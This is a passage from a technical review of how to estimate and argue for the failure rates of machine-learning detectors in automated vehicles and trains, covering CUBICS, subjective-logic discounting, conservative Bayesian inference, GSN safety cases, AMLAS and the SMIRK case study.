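*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses fewer and larger regions. It describes operating conditions with variables such as weather and time of day, and treats each combination of values as a situation with its own safety contract and success rate. The evidence can come from a component in "shadow mode", in which the car records the component's outputs but does not act on them.

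With the uniform starting distribution used earlier for direct measurement, the estimated success rate after $r_i$ successes and $s_i$ failures in situation $i$ is

$$\frac{r_i+1}{r_i+s_i+2}$$

Because the car may not know for certain which situation it is in, CUBICS divides each observation among the situations according to their probabilities $P_i$:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + P_i\,x, \qquad s_i \leftarrow s_i + P_i\,(1-x)$$

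where $x$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the weather is dry with a probability of 80 per cent and rainy with a probability of 20 per cent, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the dry situation and 0.2 to the rainy one.

This rule ignores that a failure is evidence about the situation. Suppose the detector misses 2 per cent of people in dry weather and 20 per cent in rain. By Bayes' rule, a miss raises the probability of rain from 20 to 71 per cent, so most of that miss should count towards the rainy situation. If the car can never judge the weather better than 80 per cent dry and 20 per cent rain, the rule's estimates for both situations drift towards the overall average of 5.6 per cent. The weighted sum is then still correct for the present mix of weather, but it would not change if rain became more common, even though the method should help developers predict that change.

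Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS in a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, and it recovered those rates over 5,000 cycles. But the car's situation was always known in the simulation, so the test didn't show how well the rule for dividing observations works.

### A detector in fog

For a more realistic test, Herd and colleagues trained YOLOv12, a widely used object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images labelled with weather and time of day. They then counted how many people the detector found in the validation images.

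| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |

One minus the recall is not the failure rate of a safety contract, because the count includes people who are far away or almost completely hidden. The differences in recall between situations are still informative. In fog, the detector found 5 of 22 people, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for recall of 8 to 45 per cent if the 22 results are independent. Even 45 per cent is far below the average of 65 per cent, so the data already suggest that recall in fog is inadequate. Herd and colleagues instead place fog among the situations where recall "appears adequate" but needs more testing. More tests are necessary only to measure how poor the recall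 is.

When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one estimate, they got the same mean as from the pooled count, 0.653. The agreement does not confirm the method, because the weights came from the same data set. If $n_i$ of the $n$ people appear in situation $i$, and the detector finds $r_i$ of them, then

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{r_i}{n_i} = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{n}$$

apart from the small effect of the starting distribution. The two means would have agreed however badly the detector performed in fog.

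The combined estimate had about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled one. On the scale that Herd and colleagues use, the 24,650 observations then count for only about 1,150. The 95 per cent interval becomes about 4.6 times as wide, going from roughly ±0.6 percentage points to ±2.7. They conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident. But if the people in the images were independent random draws from operation, ordinary probability theory would give both estimates the same uncertainty, even if recall differed between situations. The extra width comes from the rules of subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain beliefs that CUBICS uses to combine the situations. A wider interval may be sensible if the operational profile could change, but the width of this one does not depend on how large a change is expected.

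The division into situations becomes useful when the weights change. People in fog at dawn or dusk make up only 0.09 per cent of the data set, so they have almost no effect on the average. Now suppose that a carmaker wants to sell the car in a coastal region where they make up 10 per cent, and that recall in the other situations, taken together, stays at 0.654. The overall recall is then

$$0.9 \times 0.654 + 0.1 \times 0.25 \approx 0.61$$

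If recall in fog is between 8 and 45 per cent, the overall figure is between about 0.60 and 0.63. To measure recall in fog to within 5 percentage points, the developers would need about 290 people in fog instead of 22. At the rate they appear in the validation set of 10,000 images, finding that many would take roughly 130,000 images, so it would be better to record in fog.

Situations with little data are also sensitive to wrong weather labels. When Herd and colleagues moved growing shares of the clear-day results into other situations, the estimates rose. They conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations rather than creating false confidence. However, their formulas suggest that mislabelling can create false confidence in the estimate for fog. If only 1 per cent of the clear-day results, 42 people, are mislabelled as fog, the estimated recall in fog rises from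 0.25 to 0.51, and the calculated uncertainty falls by almost two-thirds because the situation seems to contain more data.

### Classes that the network treats alike

Dong and colleagues define regions by pixel distance, and CUBICS defines them by conditions that people can name. A network may divide its inputs quite differently, so *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) derives the regions from the network itself. The paper applies this method to obstacle detection on driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h.

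Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output. For example, a picture of a fallen tree might darken step by step while the network still outputs "obstacle", so the bright and dark pictures belong to the same class. If every gradual change from the tree to a picture of a cow passes through images that the network classifies as empty, the tree and the cow belong to different classes. To calculate the classes, the method approximates the network's layers with smooth functions.

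Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turn this into a formula for the probability of overlooking an obstacle:

$$p_{\text{miss}} \approx \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{missed}} p_c + p_*$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that a random image falls into class $c$, and the sum covers all known classes of overlooked obstacles. The last term, $p_*$, is the probability that the image falls into a class nobody has found yet. This is the same weighted sum as before, with a failure rate of 1 for the overlooked classes, 0 for the other known classes and, as a precaution, 1 for all unknown classes. The total therefore includes undiscovered weaknesses, which CUBICS leaves out.

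To check for unknown classes, Gleirscher and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to complete a set of stickers. If the classes have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_\ell$, the expected number of images needed to see each of them at least once is

$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(1-e^{-p_i x}\right)\right) dx$$

The developers add a hypothetical extra class with probability $p_u$, calculate how many more images they would need to find it, and test that many. If no such class turns up, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude, with the chosen confidence, that the list is complete. That conclusion is too strong, because classes rarer than $p_u$ may still exist. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out a class with a probability of $10^{-4}$ at 95 per cent confidence takes 30,000 images.

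The test can require many images when there are many classes. No public data set of real obstacles on railway tracks existed, so Peleska and colleagues invented an example. It has ten types of obstacle, of which at most two appear at once, giving 55 combinations. With three classes for each combination, there are 165 classes of missed obstacles and as many of false alarms, each with a probability of about 0.012 per cent. By the formula above, seeing all 330 at least once takes about 53,000 images on average, and the test needs several such batches. Seven batches would use about as many images as plain random sampling, which would take 367,702 to measure a miss rate of 4 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence.

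Peleska and colleagues also prefer their method because they doubt that images which look varied to a person exercise different parts of the network, and they want the test to cover the classes that the network forms. However, how a class is calculated depends on the network's output, not on the scene. An image of an obstacle could change gradually into one of an empty track while the network reports "no obstacle" throughout. The class would then contain both correct and wrong answers, and its failure rate would be neither 0 nor 1.

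For the train as a whole, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each of two detection channels in a module misses 4 per cent of obstacles, so that both miss the same obstacle 0.16 per cent of the time. With two obstacles a day, one module overlooks about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ obstacles per hour. Using three such modules, and braking the train as soon as they disagree, reduces this to $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$, well below the tolerable rate of $10^{-7}$. The 4 per cent is an assumption guided by published error rates, not a result of the class-based test. The calculation is also valid only if all six channels fail independently. A condition that hid one obstacle in 800,000 from every channel would be enough by itself to push the rate above the tolerable level.

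### Coarse regions and fine regions

The methods place different demands on the inputs within a region:

| Method | Region | What has to hold inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Nearly identical inputs | One correct label, and inputs spread evenly |
| Herd and colleagues | A combination of named conditions | A constant failure rate |
| Peleska and colleagues | Inputs linked by an unchanging output | The network always right or always wrong |

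Large regions can easily violate the requirement for a constant failure rate. If developers divide encounters only by weather and time of day, the region "clear, daytime" contains people with and without hidden legs. The weighted sum would then be wrong for the district full of parked cars, even with perfect data on its weather. Herd and colleagues give a similar example, in which failures cluster among people in dark clothing at night. Developers can correct this by making the triggering condition a separate variable, but they first have to discover it by analyzing insufficiencies.

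Splitting the domain by every variable that might matter would leave too few encounters in each situation. The seven variables in the earlier section on coverage form 960 combinations. If 40,000 encounters were spread evenly over them, each combination would get about 42. With no failures, 42 encounters support an upper bound of 7 per cent on the failure rate. The weighted sum of the 960 bounds is also 7 per cent for the component as a whole, although 40,000 failure-free encounters taken together support a bound of 0.0075 per cent. In real traffic, many combinations would be empty. Even with a small number of situations, the test by Herd and colleagues contained only one truck in fog at night. The detector missed it, and CUBICS estimated a recall of one-third, a figure that comes mostly from the starting distribution.

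Developers should therefore keep the pooled bound for the operational profile they tested, and use the regions to work out how the failure rate would change under another profile. A few regions are enough for this, as long as their borders follow the triggering conditions with the largest effects.

If many conditions matter, the developers can use data from some regions to help estimate the failure rates in others. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical or factored models for this. In a simple version, each condition multiplies the failure rate by a fixed factor. If fog triples the rate and darkness doubles it, the rate on a foggy night is six times as high, and every encounter in fog or darkness helps to estimate it. The seven variables then require one basic rate and 13 factors, which makes 14 numbers instead of 960.

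Such a model assumes that conditions do not interact in unexpected ways, but Wan and Wang's tests with combined disturbances showed that they sometimes do. The developers therefore have to check the model's predictions for the combinations that matter most. If the model predicts that the detector misses 2 per cent of half-hidden people on foggy nights, they can stage 300 such encounters and expect about 6 misses. If they see 12 or more, which would happen only about 2 per cent of the time if the prediction were right, they should give that combination its own region.

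## Combining the two by adjusting confidence in the measured rate

Splitting the inputs into situations changes the estimated failure rate. Developers can instead keep the measured rate and use their other evidence to decide how confident to be in it. They can use subjective logic to lower their confidence when they have doubts about the test, or conservative Bayesian inference to raise it when they had good reasons, before the test, to expect a reliable component.

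### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, which CUBICS applies to each situation separately, describes a claim by three numbers that add up to 1. Belief $b$ is the support for the claim, disbelief $d$ is the support for its opposite, and uncertainty $u$ is the part that the evidence leaves open. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculate them from $r$ successes and $s$ failures:

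$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The three numbers together are called an opinion. The uncertainty is 1 before any tests and shrinks as tests accumulate. The estimated success rate is $b + u/2$. This equals the mean of the Beta distribution that direct measurement gives when it starts from a uniform distribution, so a single opinion adds nothing to the earlier calculation.

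The new element is trust discounting. If the developers' belief that the measurement is trustworthy is $t$, the opinion becomes

$$b' = t\,b, \qquad d' = t\,d, \qquad u' = 1 - t\,(b+d)$$

A discount shrinks both belief and disbelief, and uncertainty grows by the total they lose. It therefore expresses ignorance rather than evidence of failure. If developers find that wrong labels have hidden ten failures, they should add ten failures to the count, because a discount would also reduce disbelief. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* makes the same distinction by treating a violated safety indicator as counter-evidence rather than added uncertainty.

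### Recognising construction signs

Herd and Burton apply this to a network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They focus on construction signs because a car that drives itself on the motorway must return control to the driver at roadworks. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98 per cent. The corresponding opinion is $(0.975,\ 0.021,\ 0.004)$.

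They give 0.956 to 0.991 as the 95 per cent interval for recall and suggest using the lower limit. Those figures are actually the 99 per cent interval, and the 95 per cent interval is 0.962 to 0.989. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary by Fraunhofer IKS, where both researchers worked, gives a lower limit of 96 per cent, which fits the correct interval.

Herd and Burton then discount recall for imperfect calibration. They measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the sign is there, 0 if not). The score is 0.004, where 0 is perfect. They convert this score into the opinion $(0.995,\ 0.004,\ 0.0002)$ and use its belief, 0.995, as the trust $t$. This reduces the lower limit for recall to 94 per cent.

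The printed uncertainty of 0.0002 fits the whole test set of 12,629 images, most of which show other signs. Using only the 480 images would give $2/482 \approx 0.004$. The table shows the effect of both corrections. Its second column gives the number of images that would produce each opinion's uncertainty.

| Opinion about recall | Equivalent images | Lower limit, 95% interval | Lower limit, 99% interval |
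|---|---|---|---|
| Without a discount | 480 | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Discounted, printed uncertainty | 227 | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Discounted, uncertainty from 480 images | 155 | 94.3% | 92.9% |

The two mistakes nearly cancel, so the final figure of 94 per cent is about right by the paper's own method.

It is less clear that the recall should be discounted for calibration at all. Herd and Burton argue that a badly calibrated network may misclassify signs and so distort the recall. But a misclassified construction sign is already one of the 10 misses. The network picks the class with the highest score, so the 470 signs it recognised still count whether its confidence in them was 0.6 or 0.99. Temperature scaling can improve the Brier score without changing any classification, so developers could use it to raise the discounted recall even though the network recognises no more signs. The discount also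 counts the misses twice, in the recall and in the Brier score.

Calibration matters for some claims, such as the claim that a later stage can rely on the network's confidence when the camera and the map disagree. But if the claim is about recall at a fixed threshold, poor calibration is no reason to doubt the count.

Incomplete coverage is a better reason to adjust confidence in the measured rate, because the network may do worse in conditions missing from the data. Herd and Burton assumed several values for coverage rather than measuring it. The lower limit stays at 94 per cent if the data cover 99.9 per cent of the specified conditions, but falls to 91 per cent at 99 per cent coverage and 70 per cent at 90 per cent coverage.

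These reductions are too large. Suppose the missing conditions make up 10 per cent of operation and the network misses every sign in them. If its recall elsewhere is at least 94 per cent, its overall recall is at least $0.9 \times 0.94 \approx 85$ per cent. The discounted limit of 70 per cent is well below this worst case. Developers who know roughly what share of operation the missing conditions make up can get a better bound from the weighted sum used earlier for inputs that the sample lacks.

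### Discounting 40,000 encounters

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses opinions like these to judge whether a component meets a numerical safety requirement. The earlier record of 39,800 successes and 200 failures can illustrate how discounts affect a long test record, with an assumed target success rate of at least 98 per cent.

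If the developers put 99 per cent trust in the labels and 99.5 per cent in the choice of test routes, the total trust is about 98.5 per cent. The lower limit of the 95 per cent interval then drops to 96.3 per cent, below the target, and the estimated success rate falls from 99.5 to 98.76 per cent:

$$0.985 \times 0.995 + 0.015 \times 0.5 \approx 0.9876$$

Another operator, conditional deduction, leads to the same sum. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, use it to connect the assumptions $A$ of a safety contract with its guarantees $G$:

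$$P(G) = P(A)\,P(G \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(G \mid \text{not } A)$$

If the assumptions hold with a probability of 98.5 per cent and nothing is known about the component when they do not, the result is again 98.76 per cent. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the adjusted rate alone which operator was used, and needs to see the separate inputs.

Deduction has the advantage that developers can replace the 50 per cent with evidence. The traffic-sign contract includes the resilience claim that the car detects when an assumption is violated, for example by a faulty camera, and switches the function off. If tests show that this works in 80 per cent of such cases, the success rate becomes $0.985 \times 0.995 + 0.015 \times 0.8 \approx 99.2$ per cent. Developers can then calculate how much a better monitor would raise this rate.

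Trust discounting also limits how much evidence any test can provide. With 99 per cent trust, the uncertainty can never fall below 0.01, which corresponds to 198 tests. The 40,000 encounters then count as only 197 tests. Even endless testing without a failure would support only an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the failure rate. To support a rate below $10^{-5}$, the developers would need a trust of at least 99.9993 per cent, and nobody can justify a judgement about calibration or coverage to that precision.

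Small changes in the trust can also change whether the record meets the target. Reducing the trust from 99.5 to 99 per cent reduces the lower limit for the record from 98.2 per cent, which meets the target, to 97.2 per cent, which does not.

Taken more literally, 99 per cent trust means a 1 per cent chance that the test record is worthless, in which case every success rate is equally plausible. Compared with this reading, the discounted opinion overstates the risk of a moderate error. It gives about a 9 per cent chance that the success rate is below 98 per cent, rather than about 1 per cent. It also understates the risk of a disastrous error, giving practically no chance that the component fails more than half the time, rather than 0.5 per cent.

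Herd and Burton acknowledge that their distributions express "subjective trust" and that further work must show how well they match the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, developers can use discounts to compare how much different doubts matter, but they should not base the release of a component on whether a discounted limit meets its target.

### Starting with confidence in the component

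Conservative Bayesian inference, mentioned earlier as a remedy for dependent tests, can also reduce the number of tests needed. The method assumes the worst about everything the assessor's evidence doesn't establish. Bishop and colleagues described it in 2011, and Strigini and Povyakalo applied it in 2013 to software that may be free of faults.

Suppose the assessor believes with probability $T$ that the component never fails. The remaining probability, $1-T$, could belong to any failure rate. The developers want to claim a rate below $p$ after $n$ tests without a failure. If the true rate were far above $p$, the tests would probably have exposed it, and if it were below $p$, the claim would be true. The worst case is therefore a rate just above $p$. With Bayes' rule, this gives

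$$\text{confidence} \;\ge\; \frac{T}{T + (1-T)(1-p)^n}$$

For $p = 0.001$ and 95 per cent confidence, the required numbers of tests are:

| Prior confidence that the component never fails | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,140 |
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 80% | 1,558 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 tests, and a prior confidence of 90 per cent reduces that number by three-quarters. An assessor with a prior confidence of 10 per cent needs more tests than the rule requires, which is possible because classical and Bayesian confidence mean different things. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs no tests, so the argument depends entirely on the reasons for being sure.

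A pedestrian detector that never fails is not credible. The assessor can instead state a probability $T$ that the failure rate is at most some small value $\varepsilon$. The worst case then puts this probability at $\varepsilon$ itself, and the confidence is at least

$$\frac{T(1-\varepsilon)^n}{T(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-T)(1-p)^n}$$

With $T = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the number of tests rises only from 747 to 830. With $\varepsilon = 5 \times 10^{-4}$, it rises to 1,494. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$ unless the assessor has further evidence.

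*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this version to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for automated cars. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude that they are at least as safe, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

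The method also shows how much a complete starting distribution can add to confidence unnoticed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a claim that software has a probability of about 99 per cent of handling its next 46 demands. With the uniform distribution, 4,602 successful demands are enough to support the claim. They then keep only how much probability that distribution places below $10^{-6}$, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and above $10^{-4}$. The worst case consistent with these three values requires 46,861 demands. The tenfold difference comes from the exact shape of the uniform distribution, for which an assessor rarely has any evidence.

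The worst case depends on the claim. Suppose an assessor with $T = 0.9$ for "never fails" has seen 747 successful tests and now wants to know the chance of a failure in the next 7,470 encounters. If the assessor reuses the worst case from above, with the remaining probability at $p = 0.001$, the answer is 5 per cent. The correct answer is 7.3 per cent, because the worst case for this claim is a failure rate of about one in 3,000. A component with that rate would probably pass the 747 tests and then fail in the following 7,470 encounters. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake always makes the result too optimistic.

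### When the test reveals a failure

A single failure disproves the claim that the component never fails, so the assessor's prior confidence in that claim no longer helps. The remaining probability could belong to any failure rate up to 1, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero however many successful tests follow. Salako and Muhammad point out that to avoid this, the assessor needs stronger evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

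The version with $\varepsilon$ has the same problem. "At most $10^{-4}$" includes zero, and a component with a failure rate of zero could not have produced the failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues therefore add a lower limit, the best rate that current technology can achieve. In the example with $p = 0.001$, $T = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, one failure raises the number of tests from 830 to about 7,660 if that limit is $10^{-6}$, and to about 5,400 if it is $10^{-5}$. The result depends strongly on this limit, which has little to do with the component. Both numbers are also higher than the 4,740 or so tests that classical statistics requires with one failure, so the prior confidence no longer reduces the amount of testing.

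This makes the method a poor fit for the detector with 200 failures in 40,000 encounters. Its measured failure rate of 0.5 per cent is too high to support any earlier confidence in a rate below $10^{-4}$, and with so many failures the count alone gives a good estimate. The method is more useful for parts that developers expect to pass a test without a failure, such as a simple program that stops the car when the camera and the radar disagree.

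### Whether insufficiency evidence can justify the prior confidence

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose to derive the prior confidence from work done during development. They divide a classifier's failure rate into three parts:

- errors that no classifier could avoid, because even people disagree about the right label
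- errors due to the limits of the chosen type of network
- errors that remain because training did not find the best network of that type

Good development should bring the last two parts to zero, much as careful programming aims at fault-free software. There is research on training methods that provably find the best solution. But the best fit to the training data may perform badly on other inputs, so such a proof is weak evidence about the failure rate in operation.

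The worked example uses robustness verification. The inputs lie on a line, and a verification program proves for each test input that the network's output stays the same within a certain distance of that input. If these verified intervals cover 95 per cent of the line and inputs are spread evenly, the failure rate is at most 5 per cent, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$. $T$ is the assessor's prior confidence that the program contains no error and that all inputs within an interval have the same correct label.

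This works on a line, but images have too many dimensions for it, which was also the problem with the grid of cells that Dong and colleagues used. Even in ten dimensions, a million boxes with sides of 0.1 cover at most one ten-thousandth of the space. Real images do not fill this space evenly, so developers could instead measure the share of new images that fall within a verified region. A photograph of a different street differs from every test image in nearly all its pixels, so that share would be practically zero and $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1. Verification around test images is therefore good evidence about brittleness but gives almost no prior confidence in a low failure rate.

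The failure budget is more promising because it produces a failure rate that an assessor can form a view about before the final test. But its statistical confidence accounts only for chance variation, and no formula gives the probability that the list of causes is complete and the measurements are representative of operation.

Past experience could supply one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved to be as safe as expected. If a company has developed eight detectors with the same methods and all eight had failure rates below $10^{-4}$, the formula for the estimated success rate gives $9/10$. Establishing this takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters per detector, or 240,000 in total. A fleet in service may provide them, but a company with its first product has no comparable data.

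Even a long record may not apply to the next version. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that small software changes can shift behaviour considerably and make earlier experience unrepresentative. It concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less test driving.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues base their prior confidence mainly on evidence from outside the network. They imagine a car with a relatively simple safety system that uses no machine learning, can bring the car to a safe stop, and can be verified by conventional means. This can justify prior confidence in the whole car, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the detector's own failure rate.

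Zhao, Banks and colleagues call justifying $T$ an open challenge and expect expert judgement to remain necessary. Insufficiency evidence can make a value such as 90 per cent more or less plausible, but nobody has yet shown how to calculate that value. Developers should therefore report the required number of tests for several values of $T$, as in the table above, so that an assessor can see how much the conclusion depends on judgement.

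### Counting the same evidence twice

Both methods assume that the additional evidence is separate from the test result. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, call two opinions independent if their evidence does not overlap. Independent opinions about the same claim can be added up, whereas dependent ones should be averaged. If two teams each test 480 different construction signs and find 470, together they have found 940 out of 960, and the lower limit of the 95 per cent interval rises from 96.2 to 96.8 per cent. If both teams used the same 480 images, the second report adds no new evidence and the limit should stay at 96.2 per cent.

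The opposite mistake is to count the same doubt twice. If developers have already discounted recall because the lens may be dirty, they must not discount the claim about the whole component for the same reason. Herd, Kelly and colleagues mark such an assumption as "consumed" where it enters the calculation.

In conservative Bayesian inference, double counting can be hard to notice because $T$ does not show that the data have already been used once. Suppose an assessor starts out 50 per cent sure that a component never fails and then sees 2,197 successful tests. By the formula above, the confidence in a failure rate below 0.001 rises to 90 per cent. If the developers present this 90 per cent as prior confidence and enter the same 2,197 tests again, they get 98.8 per cent, although no new tests have been run.

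In practice, this double counting is usually less obvious. Developers often use images from the final test set to measure recall in darkness, add artificial fog or verify robustness. Good results on these images raise the prior confidence, and the same images raise confidence again when they are counted as successful tests. To avoid this, developers should use separate encounters for setting the prior and for the final test, and record $T$ and the reasons for it before the final test begins.

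Separate data can still share a mistake. If the specification forgot wheelchair users, they may be missing from the labels in both sets. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the final test cannot reveal the relevant failures, so that even a bad component passes. The confidence is then

$$\frac{T}{T + (1-T)\left[\delta + (1-\delta)(1-p)^n\right]}$$

However large $n$ becomes, $\delta$ remains in the denominator. If $\delta$ is 10 per cent, an assessor who starts with $T = 0.5$ can never become more than 91 per cent confident. With $T = 0.9$, the limit is 98.9 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent confidence takes 879 tests instead of 747.

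Further successful tests can even reduce confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* considers assessors who cannot rule out that successive test outcomes depend on each other. If their prior evidence is weak, a very long run of successes eventually lowers their worst-case confidence in the claim, because strongly dependent tests would also produce such a run. Developers in this position gain more from examining the test than from extending it. For example, they can add recordings in which the detector is known to miss a wheelchair user and see whether the people checking the results notice the miss.

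## Writing the safety case and having it challenged

By this stage the developers of the detector have a test record, a list of measured weaknesses, and reasons to trust or doubt each of them. An assessor who receives only a stack of reports can't tell which result supports which claim, so the developers write out the argument that connects the results to the claims, often as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

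A GSN diagram shows each claim, called a goal, in a box. Arrows lead from a goal to the smaller goals that support it, sometimes through a strategy, which explains how they support it. The lowest goals point to items of evidence, called solutions. Other boxes hold the context in which a goal applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a strategy. According to *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guidance page from the British Ministry of Defence, claim trees are a simplified version of GSN.

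Take the detector with 200 failures in 40,000 encounters, a limit of 0.6 per cent and the failure budget set out earlier. A small version of its argument has these parts:

- Goal 1: in its operational design domain, the detector breaks its safety contract in at most 0.6 per cent of encounters. The context is the contract, the operational design domain and the operational profile.
- Strategy: argue from the measured failure rate and, separately, from the causes of failure. Either argument is meant to be enough.
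- Goal 2: the failure rate is at most 0.56 per cent. The solution is the test record.
- Goal 3: hidden legs, darkness and a dirty lens together cause failures in at most 0.5 per cent of encounters. The solutions are the measurements for each weakness.
- Goal 4: all other causes contribute at most 0.1 per cent. The solution is the count of 20 unexplained failures.

Goal 2 supports Goal 1 by measuring the failure rate directly, while Goals 3 and 4 support it by examining the insufficiencies. Evidence about a monitor belongs under Goal 3, next to the weakness whose errors the monitor catches. A report on the training data also belongs under Goal 3, to explain why a weakness has shrunk. If the monitor is part of the component, the test record under Goal 2 already includes its effect, so the developers must not lower the measured failure rate again to account for it.

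An assessor can doubt this argument's evidence, context or inference. The test record may contain wrong labels (evidence), the operational profile may not match the district where the car will drive (context), or Goals 3 and 4 may not imply Goal 1 (inference), for instance because two weaknesses together cause more failures than the budget allows. Wherever such a doubt arises, the developers can add an assurance claim point, a small mark that leads to a separate confidence argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which maintains the notation, added claim points in version 3 of its *GSN Community Standard* (2021). Claim points keep the main argument short, but they also make it easy to leave the doubts for later and never write them up.

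### What ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS require

For cars, the reference document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, whose first edition was published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Its chapter on assurance arguments has separate clauses on categories of evidence (8.5.2), "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments" (8.6) and evaluating the argument (8.7).

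The requirements, which Hawkins (2025) summarises in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, leave room for both kinds of argument. Each refined safety requirement must trace back to either (a) a requirement on the whole system, an assumption or a critical scenario, or (b) a possible cause of an insufficiency or a triggering condition. A limit on the overall failure rate would qualify under (a), and a minimum recall for people with hidden legs under (b). The developers must also report the known insufficiencies, and the inputs on which they occur, to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. Hawkins's summary includes no requirement to convert the insufficiencies into a failure rate.

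*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a more detailed procedure from the University of York. It has six stages, each with a GSN template for the developers to fill in.

| Stage | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's safety requirements follow from the hazards of the whole system in a described environment |
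| 2. Requirements | Requirements on performance and robustness capture the intent of those safety requirements |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Learning | The type of model and the training suit the task, and the model passes internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that had no part in development |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets them on the final hardware, inside the whole system and during use |

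The templates cover what developers need to argue but not how low a failure rate has to be. The open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise metrics and how to justify the four properties of the data in terms of safety. They also leave confidence arguments out of the templates to keep the diagrams clear, so a team that only fills in the templates will have no confidence arguments.

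Paterson and colleagues want the verification data in stage 5 to over-represent realistic situations that are likely to cause problems. If the safety case is based on direct measurement, the developers therefore need a separate random sample to measure the failure rate.

### Other industries

AMLAS has also supported guidance from England's National Health Service and the British defence laboratory Dstl. In medicine, a model can get a good overall score that doesn't reflect the hazard at all. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer diagnosis tool, already in clinical use, that can correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map, an error that would still be counted as a correct diagnosis. Clinicians and engineers who applied AMLAS to a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients therefore defined particular unsafe treatments and worked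 out how the model could contribute to them.

Pai expects both a numerical target and an assurance level for aviation. Researchers have applied all of AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, whose safety argument is built around two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. In rail, Gleirscher and colleagues start from a tolerable hazard rate, while Schnitzer and colleagues start from a list of concerns. Neither group shows how to turn one kind of argument into the other.

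### SMIRK, a complete public case

SMIRK, the emergency-braking system introduced earlier, has a complete published safety case for its machine-learning component, which combines a YOLOv5 detector with the monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The team, from Swedish companies and research institutes, followed AMLAS and produced all 34 documents it prescribes. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

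*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports these results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

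The first two rows give rates over all images, including the few without a pedestrian. The component with its monitor finds the pedestrian in 98.0 per cent of the images that contain one. Its largest error in locating a pedestrian is 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50.

The component fails the requirement in the last row. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the test allowed it in up to 3 per cent, and the paper concludes that the component meets every requirement. The other limits are also weakly justified. The 93 per cent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier paper inspired the limits on misses and false positives. The team checked the 93 per cent in tests, but derived none of these limits from a tolerable number of collisions.

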